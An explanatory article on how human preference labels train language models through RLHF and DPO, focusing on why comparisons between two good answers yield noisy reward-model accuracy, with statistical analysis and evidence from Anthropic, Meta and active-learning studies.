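# The training value of human preference labels when both model outputs are good

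## How a preference label becomes a training signal

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater thinks is better. Developers of language models collect thousands, sometimes millions, of these labels so they can train a model towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity or tact. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

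When one of the two answers is plainly bad, it is obvious what the model should learn from the label. But language models have improved, so raters now often compare two good answers. The value of a label on such a pair depends on how the training procedure uses it.

The procedure predates chatbots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward from its environment, such as the score in a video game. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) dealt with tasks that have no such score. Instead, a human overseer compared short segments of a program's behaviour and said which was better. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to many kinds of instructions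 and produced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Their three training stages became the standard outline.

### One pair, from prompt to policy

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate those answers. The model being trained is called the policy.

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert asks two commercial chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat rhymed couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other is looser, and its fish has three seconds of memory and hopes for a castle. Both do what the prompt asks. Suppose a single policy had written both, as is more usual in training. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so running the same prompt twice gives two different poems.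 A rater reads them and picks the couplets. The dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected poem.

That row goes to the reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of a next word. The reward model scores both poems, and the training step raises the chosen poem's score relative to the rejected one's.

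In the third stage, the policy answers a new set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) that have no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The rater's fondness for couplets therefore affects the policy only through a small change in how the reward model scores poems, and perhaps other things too.

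### From choices to scores

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It gives every answer a score *r* and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the difference in scores is zero. If the scores measure true quality, their difference is the quality gap between the two outputs, and the formula gives how often a rater will pick the better one.

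| Quality gap | Rater picks the better answer | Two independent raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 0 | 50% (neither is better) | 50% |

In the middle row, one answer is better, but only 55 of 100 labels favor it. Two raters would therefore agree on this pair about as often as if they had chosen at random, so their agreement rate alone wouldn't reveal that one answer is better. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, averaged over easy and hard pairs.

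To fit the reward model, developers minimise this loss over all the rows:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores the two poems equally, the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen poem 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The size of the correction is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the other poem, which is 0.5, 0.12 and 0.88 in these three cases.

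Suppose three pairs have true gaps of 2, 0.2 and 0, each pair has one label, and the reward model scores both members of every pair equally. The loss is 0.69 and the correction is 0.5 for all three pairs, because the true gap does not appear in the formula. The size of the correction depends on how far the reward model's current prediction is from the label, so a label that arose by chance produces the same correction here as one on which every rater would agree.

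This would do no harm if the same pair had many labels, because opposite corrections would cancel and the score difference would settle where σ matches the raters' split. That difference is 2 for a split of 88 to 12 and 0 for an even split. When a pair has only one label, any cancelling has to come from other pairs that the reward model treats as similar.

Raters often record how much better the chosen answer is. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work on Anthropic's Claude models, that does not allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these grades to chosen and rejected before training. Ouyang's team encouraged labelers to mark ties between outputs of similar quality, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. The team also asked labelers to rank four to nine answers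 at a time and split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers without ties gives 36 pairs, and the pair of first and ninth place has the same weight in the loss as the pair of fourth and fifth.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves it unchanged, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A label on two excellent poems has the same form as a label on two dreadful ones, so the reward model can't learn from either label alone whether the chosen poem is good.

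### What the policy maximises

The policy's objective in the third stage has two parts:

average reward-model score − β × KL(policy, reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference's. Each answer the policy produces contributes the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. An answer that is ten times as probable under the policy contributes the logarithm of ten, about 2.3. The KL is the average of these logarithms over the policy's answers, and β is the penalty per unit of KL.

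According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it trained on, and without the penalty, the policy would move away from such answers. The policy might also produce only a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty to curb over-optimization, in which the reward-model score rises while true quality stagnates or falls.

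The policy that maximises this objective exactly multiplies each answer's probability under the reference by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, an answer that the reward model scores 0.2 above a rival has its odds against that rival multiplied by e², or about seven, even though raters facing a gap of 0.2 favour the higher-scored answer only slightly more often than chance. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the calculation shows that a small score difference can produce a large change in the policy's odds.

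Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the same formula to obtain direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on rows of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is its log-probability under the policy relative to the reference model. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is largest when the rejected answer scores higher than the chosen one.

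Developers prefer on-policy data. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means samples from the latest version of the policy, but Lambert notes a looser usage for preference data that includes samples from the current family of models. Models differ in their writing patterns, so a reward model is more reliable on answers from close relatives of the models it learned from. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from supervised policies, with some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Because both answers in an on-policy pair come from models of similar skill, a developer with a good policy is mostly asking raters to compare two good answers.

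### Why developers asked for comparisons

Developers moved towards comparisons mainly because judging an answer is easier than writing one, even though a written demonstration gives the model a whole answer to copy and a comparison gives it only one bit. A rater who could not write a decent poem about a goldfish can still tell a decent one from a bad one. Comparing is also easier than grading. As Zhao puts it, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

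The other reason was the quality of the demonstrations. In 2023, while building Llama 2, its family of openly released models, Meta compared annotators' answers with the fine-tuned model's on 180 examples and found that the model's were often competitive. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and shifted its annotation effort to comparisons, collecting more than a million. Its developers argued that a model trained on demonstrations copies the full range of its annotators' writing, including the careless answers, and can do no better than the best writer among them. Comparisons avoid this limit because raters can recognise a good answer even if they could not have written it.

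There is decent evidence that comparisons added something beyond what demonstrations provided. About 73% of the time, labelers preferred outputs from Ouyang and colleagues' finished model to those from their largest model trained only on demonstrations. These labelers came from the same pool that had supplied the training labels, which might have inflated the result, but labelers who had supplied none showed much the same preferences.

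The case for comparisons rests on telling a good answer from a bad one, which is what Lambert has in mind when he writes that telling answers apart is far easier than generating one. Two good answers may be hard to tell apart. Lambert holds that models can still learn from pairs in which both answers are correct, provided the labels are good, but good labels are hard to get when the answers are close. As an example of how noisy this kind of data can be, he shows a live labelling screen with two ChatGPT answers that are very similar in content.

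### Three reasons a comparison stays unresolved

We call a comparison unresolved when the rater cannot reliably pick the better answer. This can happen for three reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

The two answers may be equally good, as when a user asks for the capital of France and one answer is "Paris" and the other is "It's Paris." Any preference label then reflects chance or habit, and a more expert rater or more time would not help. The reward model should give both answers the same score, but a forced choice cannot record a tie.

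Raters may also be unable to detect a real difference in quality. For example, two long proofs may look equally sound when one has a false step near the end, or two medical answers may read equally well when one gets a dose wrong. The quality gap may be very large in these cases, so the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to true quality, predicts near-unanimous labels for the better output, but raters who can't see the gap don't produce them. They have to choose on some other basis, often a surface cue, which is a feature such as length or confident phrasing that sways raters without making the answer better. If different raters rely on different cues, the result is label noise, which is error that averages out over many labels. Raters who all rely on length instead produce label bias, which is error in a consistent direction, and they may agree with one another while being wrong. Greater expertise,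 more time or a tool that checks the dose could help raters tell which output is better.

Finally, raters may want different things, as when one prefers a two-line answer and another wants the caveats. Each sees the difference clearly and would choose the same way again, yet the group's labels split evenly. No hidden fact would settle the disagreement, and extra labels only measure the split more precisely. Zhao warns against treating such disagreement as logistic noise, since a majority label can hide a minority's serious objection.

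In the Bradley-Terry model, an even split means a score difference of zero, whatever caused the split. The usual dataset does not contain the information needed to separate the causes. Asking the same rater twice would help, because someone with a settled taste should repeat the choice, while someone guessing between equal answers should often reverse it. For the faulty proof, a reference work and another half hour would make the error easier to find. An agreement rate alone cannot separate the causes, so the 27% of cases in which InstructGPT's labelers disagreed could contain all three kinds of pair in any proportion.

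## How preference data changed as models improved

Developers judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the rater's chosen answer higher. Accuracy measures agreement with labels rather than true quality, so it can fall because the reward model is missing something or because the labels are more random. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 both reported lower accuracy on the kinds of pairs that better models produce.

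### Accuracy fell on better answers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described an early assistant at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn, and rated how strongly they preferred it. The team left out every comparison with the weakest rating, which were the pairs that raters found hardest to tell apart.

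Even so, the reward model was less accurate on better answers. The researchers kept only the test pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and accuracy dropped as they raised it. They offered three explanations, but the result doesn't separate their effects. Telling sophisticated answers apart may require a more capable reward model. The dataset contained few very good answers to learn from. And two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores, so they are harder to tell apart than a random pair.

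Similar scores would lower accuracy even for a perfect reward model, because the Bradley-Terry formula predicts more evenly split labels on close pairs. The reward models that Anthropic trained only on helpfulness data matched the formula's predictions closely, so we should expect some drop in accuracy from this cause alone, but we can't tell how much. A larger reward model or more examples of excellent answers could help with the other two problems, but no reward model can predict a choice that raters make almost at random.

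Bai and colleagues predicted that further RLHF would bring diminishing returns once a policy's answers scored highly enough. Consistent with this, reward models trained on separate halves of the data began to disagree at high scores. The team responded by collecting new comparisons from its latest policies and retraining, roughly weekly, for about five weeks.

The final reward model's accuracy followed the same pattern across three sources of helpfulness data:

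| Source of the answers | Comparisons collected | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples (usually 16), picked by an earlier reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 67% |

The reward model also gave higher scores to answers from each successive source. The researchers concluded that answers became harder to tell apart as their quality rose. That is probably right, though the last source also supplied the fewest training comparisons, which could explain some of the difference.

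### Raters reported more close pairs

For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". As the labels came in, Meta trained new versions of the chat model and used them to generate the answers for later batches.

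The researchers report that the share of pairs with the lowest rating rose dramatically over those weeks, while the share with the highest rating fell. They attribute this to the better models, which left annotators choosing between "two equally high-quality responses".

Better models are a plausible cause of the change in preference data, but the task also changed and new annotators kept joining. Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. Answers to the later prompts received lower reward-model scores, which Meta took as a sign that the prompts had become harder. The average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008.

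The label "negligibly better / unsure" covers both true ties and real differences that the annotator couldn't detect. The trend in Meta's data is therefore good evidence that comparisons without a clear preference became more common, but weaker evidence that the two outputs were more often nearly equal in quality.

Meta's reward models struggled most with the pairs that annotators had rated as closest. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested each on held-out pairs of its own kind:

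| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

An accuracy of 54.7% is about what a perfect reward model would achieve on pairs with a quality gap of 0.2. The labels on the closest pairs were therefore not random, but a reward model could predict them only slightly better than chance. Changing the loss to account for the ratings left helpfulness accuracy on these pairs at 54% to 55%. Clear cases were also a minority, since overall helpfulness accuracy could be as low as 63.2% only if "significantly better" pairs made up no more than a third of the test set.

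A weak reward model could produce the same decline even if the labels were perfectly consistent. But Touvron and colleagues also report that annotators agreed with one another less often on similar answers than on distinct ones, so at least part of the problem lay in the labels. They cite annotators' subjectivity and the small details that separate similar answers.

Annotators also marked each answer in the safety data as safe or unsafe, which helps separate the quality of two answers from the difference between them. The safety reward model predicted the annotator's choice 94% of the time when only one answer was safe, 57% when both were safe and 60% when both were unsafe. Two bad answers were almost as hard to rank as two good ones. The 94% is somewhat inflated because Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, but the gap is still large. This gap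 suggests why better models make labels harder to predict: the easiest pairs to rank are those in which only one answer fails, and a better model fails less often. Only one answer was safe in 18% of Meta's safety comparisons, while both were safe in 47%.

### More labels still helped

The accuracy of Meta's reward models kept rising as the batches accumulated and had not levelled off by the end, which suggests that the later labels were still useful. About 45% of all the comparisons came from the last three batches, after the share of close pairs had risen. However, those batches also contained clearer pairs, which may account for most of the improvement. Touvron and colleagues thought that accuracy on distinct answers mattered most for improving the chat model.

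In a more direct test, Anthropic trained two policies with the same settings and number of comparisons. One used 44,000 comparisons of answers from the initial model, while the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, even though two-thirds of its labels came from sources where reward models were less accurate. Labels that are harder to predict can evidently improve a policy more, probably because they compare answers closer to those the policy now writes.

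This experiment is limited evidence about near-ties. The mixture was more varied as well as harder, and Bai and colleagues thought the quality of their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project. More importantly, the team had already removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences. The experiment supports collecting new labels on better answers, but it didn't test whether labels that the raters themselves doubted are worth keeping.

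Another Anthropic result suggests that training a reward model on many people's choices averages out some of their individual errors. On about 320 test pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and slightly more often with the largest reward model. The sample was small, and the researchers suspected that it was unrepresentative.

The forecast of diminishing returns may still be right, because five weeks of updates is a short test and the models of 2022 had far more room for improvement than today's do.

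### Similar answers and repeated choices

Later evidence helps show what makes a comparison hard. It comes from university groups comparing finished models, so it doesn't extend Meta's weekly series.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They chose 20 popular and strong models, favouring those that had already been through RLHF because they expected reward models to find them harder to judge. They then measured how often reward models, and language models acting as judges, agreed with the user's vote. They reported the results for all pairs and separately for a subset with similar responses:

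| Judge or reward model | All pairs | Similar responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.7% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Athene-RM-70B, a reward model | 66.6% | 65.8% |

These losses of less than one point don't necessarily conflict with Meta's results, in which helpfulness accuracy fell by 26 points between the clearest pairs and the closest. Meta grouped pairs by how strongly the annotator preferred one answer, not by how similar the answers were. Two answers can share nearly all their wording and differ in the one number that the user needed. Frick and colleagues also left ties out of the accuracy figures, which removed the votes most likely to come from pairs of nearly equal quality. Their result shows that similarity alone need not make a choice harder to predict, but it doesn't show that answers of nearly equal quality are easy to rank.

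The remaining pairs were not easy either. No judge or reward model reached 69% accuracy on the full set, so accuracy had less room to fall. A crude baseline that favours longer answers matched the user's vote 59.8% of the time overall and 61.3% on similar responses. Length may sway users a little more when the answers differ less in other ways, but a 1.5-point difference is weak evidence for that.

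The same benchmark includes a test free of noise from human labels. The researchers took questions with checkable answers, sampled many responses from a single model, and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. The best reward model scored the correct response higher 69% of the time, averaged over five sets of questions. On difficult graduate-level science questions, the best result from any judge or reward model was 63%. Every pair had one correct response and one incorrect one, so low accuracy does not prove that two responses are about equally good.

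Accuracy figures don't show how much of the difficulty lies with the rater. A better check is to have the same person judge the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind with recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history. The same model had written both answers, but had access to personal information about the participant for only one of them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

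When raters compared the same answers a second time, they preferred the same one in 34 of the 46 cases they had first rated "much better" (73.9%), but in only 17 of the 29 they had rated "slightly better" (58.6%). The same people rated both times, so differences in taste between people can't explain these changes. The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent for testing their reward model and used only the clear ones, which made up 291 of the 821 judgments from the main study. Another 148 (18%) were ties.

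With so few participants, the gap between strong and slight preferences is only suggestive. It would have disappeared if participants had repeated four or five more of their slight preferences. The comparison was also unusual, because how much personal detail someone wants in an answer may change from day to day, while their view of a factual error would not.

The way the researchers chose their pairs, however, may have made the answers easier to tell apart. For each participant, a language model first screened 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences linked to personal information. The ties and changes of mind therefore occurred even among pairs selected for being different. Raters might find it harder still to distinguish two ordinary, unscreened samples from one model.

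## Why close comparisons are informative in theory and noisy in practice

Anthropic's policy improved more when two-thirds of its labels came from sources where choices were harder to predict. Statistical theory suggests this is because observing the outcome of a comparison adds little information when that outcome was almost certain beforehand. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. By the same reasoning, a label on two good answers should be worth more than a label on a good answer and a terrible one. In practice, this depends on how the two answers differ and on what raters do when they can barely tell them apart.

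### The information in one label

A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 such features. If training changes only the final weights, the reward model is linear in these features. Fitting it to preference labels is then logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians).

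Write *d* for the features of answer A minus those of answer B, and *w* for the weights. The gap between the scores is w·d, so the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater picks A is p = σ(w·d). Let *y* be 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if the rater picks B. Then:

log-probability of the label = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

slope with respect to w = (y − p) d

The slope gives the size and direction of the correction that the label produces in training. At the true weights it averages zero, because *y* equals 1 with probability *p*. Its variance is the Fisher information of the label:

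Fisher information = p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The last part, d dᵀ, is the outer product, a table of the products of every pair of entries in *d*. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine the weights. It adds up across labels, and with many labels the inverse of the total approximates the variance of the estimated weights, so doubling the information halves the variance.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a tie, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. So among pairs whose features differ by equal amounts, a label on a tie carries more than twice as much information as one at a gap of 2, and about 14 times as much as one at a gap of 4.

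### Near-copies and trade-offs

That comparison holds the size of the feature difference fixed, but in real pairs it varies. Suppose an answer's quality depends on its thoroughness and its clarity, each with a true weight of 1. One answer is 3 units more thorough than its rival, and the rival is 3 units clearer. The quality gap is zero, but a label on this pair is still evidence about whether raters value thoroughness or clarity more. The label's information about the difference between the two weights is 0.25 × 3², or 2.25.

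Two near-copies might differ by only 0.1 units on each quality, again in opposite directions. The gap is still zero, but the information is 0.25 × 0.1², or 0.0025. It would take 900 labels on pairs like this to match one label on the pair with the real trade-off.

When one answer is more thorough and the other is clearer, comparing them doesn't show how strongly raters care about either quality. Raters who value both equally will split evenly, and so will raters who care about neither. To measure how much they care, a developer also needs pairs in which one answer is better overall.

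If the answers differ in only one quality, the most informative pair has a clearly better answer. With a weight of 1 on that quality, the feature difference equals the gap, and the information about the weight is the gap squared times p(1 − p). This is 0.01 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.42 at a gap of 2. It peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where raters pick the better answer 92% of the time, and then falls. So in theory, the most informative pairs are those whose answers differ a lot in ways that partly cancel out, which isn't true of every near-tie. Two samples from one good policy may differ this way if they take different approaches to the prompt, but they may also be the same answer in slightly different words.

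### Learning a scoring rule without settling the pair

A label on a close pair can help estimate the weights while giving almost no evidence about which answer in that pair is better. Developers usually buy one label per pair, but at a gap of 0.2, where a rater picks the better answer 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 270 independent labels to be right 95% of the time. At a gap of 2, where the rater is right 88% of the time, three labels are enough.

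If a developer instead used those 270 labels on 270 different pairs, each with the trade-off between thoroughness and clarity described above, the labels together would give an estimate of the difference between the two weights with a standard error of about 0.04. The reward model could then apply the weights to pairs that no one has labelled. A dataset of mostly doubtful labels can therefore still produce a good reward model, provided that the features capture what matters and the same weights apply across prompts.

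Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, reach different conclusions about the two goals. When pairs come from an unknown source and choices approach a coin flip as the gap between the two outputs shrinks, no method can guarantee an accurate ordering from a reasonable number of labels. In their proof, the number needed grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. This is a worst-case result, since the source can supply only nearly tied pairs. Ge and colleagues also identify better-behaved sources from which learning is efficient.

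If the learner can't choose the pairs, recovering the weights can be impossible even with perfect labels, for example because the pairs never vary in some important quality. Ge and colleagues show that a learner that chooses the pairs can recover the weights efficiently even from noisy answers. Their learner may ask about any two points in the feature space, whereas a developer can only use pairs of answers that a model actually wrote.

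Clear gaps matter more when the aim is to pick the best answer. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the quality lost by always taking the answer with the highest learned score. If the learned scores have a squared error of 0.001, the bound is about 0.1, ignoring constants. If the best answer nearly always beats its rivals by a clear margin, the bound falls towards 0.001, because a small scoring error then rarely changes which answer comes first.

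Luo and colleagues see this as a reason to collect high-quality comparisons with clear preferences. The argument supports using better raters, who might make the preferences clearer. It doesn't show that discarding close pairs would help, because the policy's best answers would still be just as close to one another.

### Thurstone's law and the just-noticeable difference

All of this assumes that a rater's chance of picking the better answer rises smoothly from one half as soon as the answers differ at all in quality. The assumption is older than the Bradley-Terry model. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that the impression an object makes on an observer varies from one occasion to the next. A handwriting sample, for example, may look slightly better on one occasion than on another. An observer judging two samples compares the impressions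 they make at that moment, so the better sample sometimes loses.

In the simplest version of the law, impressions of every object vary by the same amount, and that amount is the unit of the scale. The chance of preferring A is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / √2)

Here S_A and S_B are the typical impressions that the two objects make, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve very similar to the logistic function. Thurstone noticed that an observed split of 55 to 45 measures the distance between two objects more reliably than a split of 99 to 1. The weights he proposed work out to 0.63 for the first split and 0.07 for the second. The method therefore favored close pairs from the beginning, and Thurstone remarked that psychological scales depend on comparisons below or barely above the limit of what people can perceive.

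In psychology, the just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person detects at least half the time. Someone who detects a difference half the time and otherwise guesses will be right in 75% of comparisons, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.1. Thurstone treated this threshold as a point on a smooth curve and explained it by the fact that the same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. In his account, observers still choose the better object slightly more than half the time when the difference is below the threshold.

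The law assumes that observers act on every difference in their impressions, but he thought this was probably not quite true of very small differences. He ignored the problem as minor, which was reasonable for lifted weights and handwriting.

A more serious difficulty with language models is that Thurstone's scale measures perceived excellence, because he built it entirely from people's judgements. If no rater spots the false step in a proof, the faulty proof and the correct one could get the same score on his scale. The Fisher information calculation has the same limitation, because labels can only give information about qualities that influence them.

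### Which errors overturn the theory

A rater can depart from the Bradley-Terry model through random flips, a perception threshold or a bias. Under any model of the rater, the information one label carries about the quality gap between the outputs is p′² / [p(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the rater chooses the first output and p′ is the slope of p with respect to the gap. For a Bradley-Terry rater, this reduces to p(1 − p).

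Suppose first that 20% of labels flip at random, perhaps because raters click the wrong button. A choice that would have had probability *p* now has probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Second, suppose that raters guess when the quality gap between the two outputs is below a threshold of 0.5 and follow the Bradley-Terry model above it.

| Quality gap | Bradley-Terry rater | 20% of labels flipped | Guessing below a gap of 0.5 |
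|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.060 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.105 |

Random flips make every label less informative, but labels on close pairs are still more informative than labels on clear ones. The advantage of a tie over a gap of 2 even grows, from about 2.4 times to 4.5 times, because most of the information from a clear pair comes from the occasional surprising label, which is hard to distinguish from an accidental flip. A reward model trained without accounting for the flips will underestimate the gaps, estimating a true gap of 2 as about 1, but with enough labels it will still rank the two answers correctly.

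If labelers can't detect quality gaps below a threshold of 0.5, close comparisons become the least informative instead of the most. Labelers choose each answer with probability one half for any gap below that threshold, so the labels would look the same whether the gap was 0.1 or 0.4. Many labels on one pair could establish that its gap was small, but a single label can't establish that or show which answer is better.

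A real threshold would probably be gradual. Suppose a rater notices a gap of size *g* with probability 1 − e^(−g²), follows the Bradley-Terry model if they notice it, and guesses if they don't. The information is then zero at a tie, 0.003 at a gap of 0.2, 0.38 at a gap of 1 and 0.16 at a gap of 2. Moderate gaps are the most informative under this model because the chance of noticing the gap and the probability of choosing the better output after noticing it both change quickly there.

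Close comparisons are also more vulnerable to bias. Suppose a surface cue such as length adds 0.5 to the apparent quality of the worse answer. At a gap of 2, raters still choose the better answer 82% of the time. At a gap of 0.2, they choose it only 43% of the time, so collecting more labels makes a majority vote more likely to pick the worse answer. The Fisher information at the smaller gap is still about 0.245, almost the maximum, but it gives a precise estimate of the gap and the bias combined, which is wrong as an estimate of the gap alone.

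It is hard to say which of these models describes raters best. Meta's reward model predicted annotators' choices on the closest Llama 2 pairs slightly better than chance. This is weak evidence against a hard threshold that covers all such pairs, because a shared preference for longer answers would also have made the choices predictable.

### Choosing questions that a rater can answer

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which pairs to send for labelling, based on what the current model has yet to learn. The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, chooses pairs for which the model's predicted probability that raters will prefer one answer over the other is closest to one half. But the prediction may be near one half because the model hasn't yet learned what raters value, or because the answers are equally good and no label could improve the prediction.

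Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, separated the two cases using mutual information, which measures how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Their method keeps a range of hypotheses about the parameters, each weighted by how well it fits the labels so far, and scores a possible question as follows:

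value of a question = H(average prediction) − average of H(each hypothesis's prediction)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses, that raters value thoroughness and that they value clarity. If one answer is more thorough and the other is clearer, the hypotheses predict a 90% and a 10% chance that the rater picks the thorough one. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each hypothesis's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the expected information the rater's choice gives about which hypothesis is true. For two near-copies, both hypotheses predict 50%, so the choice gives no information about which is true. Uncertainty sampling would rate the two pairs equally because the average prediction is 50% for both.

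Houlsby and colleagues warn that rules which ignore this distinction can keep selecting the noisiest cases. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example from robotics, in which a household robot learns how fast its owner would like it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. A popular method, volume removal, selects questions whose answers will eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. The robot therefore divides the range in half by asking the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which the owner can't tell apart.

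Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal and the lowest under mutual information. In simulations and a user study, mutual information produced faster learning, and people found its questions easier. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a similar comparison, in which each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order. It also reports that mutual information led to fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions.

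These studies are good evidence that a question an algorithm rates as ideal can be a poor one to ask a person. But they involved short robot movements, which people can judge by watching. Mutual information favours questions that a rater could settle, but it relies on a model of the rater to predict which ones those are. If the model wrongly predicts that raters will notice large errors in proofs, the algorithm may select the proofs whose errors they miss.

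Labels for language models usually arrive in batches, and the most informative comparisons in a batch may be near-duplicates. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) therefore selects batches for variety as well as information. Maintaining many hypotheses about a large neural network also takes a lot of computation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces the computation by tracking uncertainty in a small subset of the directions in which the parameters can vary, but it tests the method on control tasks, not language models.

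*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) raises the more basic objection that reducing uncertainty about the parameters may be the wrong goal. Two reward models with different weights could still rank the answers that matter in the same order, in which case a label that distinguishes them is wasted.

### Experiments with language models

The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that uncertainty sampling is also common for language models, and presents selection by Fisher information as a better-founded alternative. Both approaches have produced gains in experiments.

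In an early test, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO. They sampled eight answers to each prompt, which gives 28 possible pairs, and used the policy's own DPO scores to predict the gap between the two answers in each pair. They then labelled the pair with the smallest predicted gap, the pair with the largest, or a random pair. Policies trained on the smallest gaps did best, followed by those trained on random pairs, then those trained on the largest gaps. The order was the same when they ranked pairs across the whole dataset instead of within each prompt.

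The advantage also lasted over three rounds of training, each with 5,000 new labels. The policy trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined.

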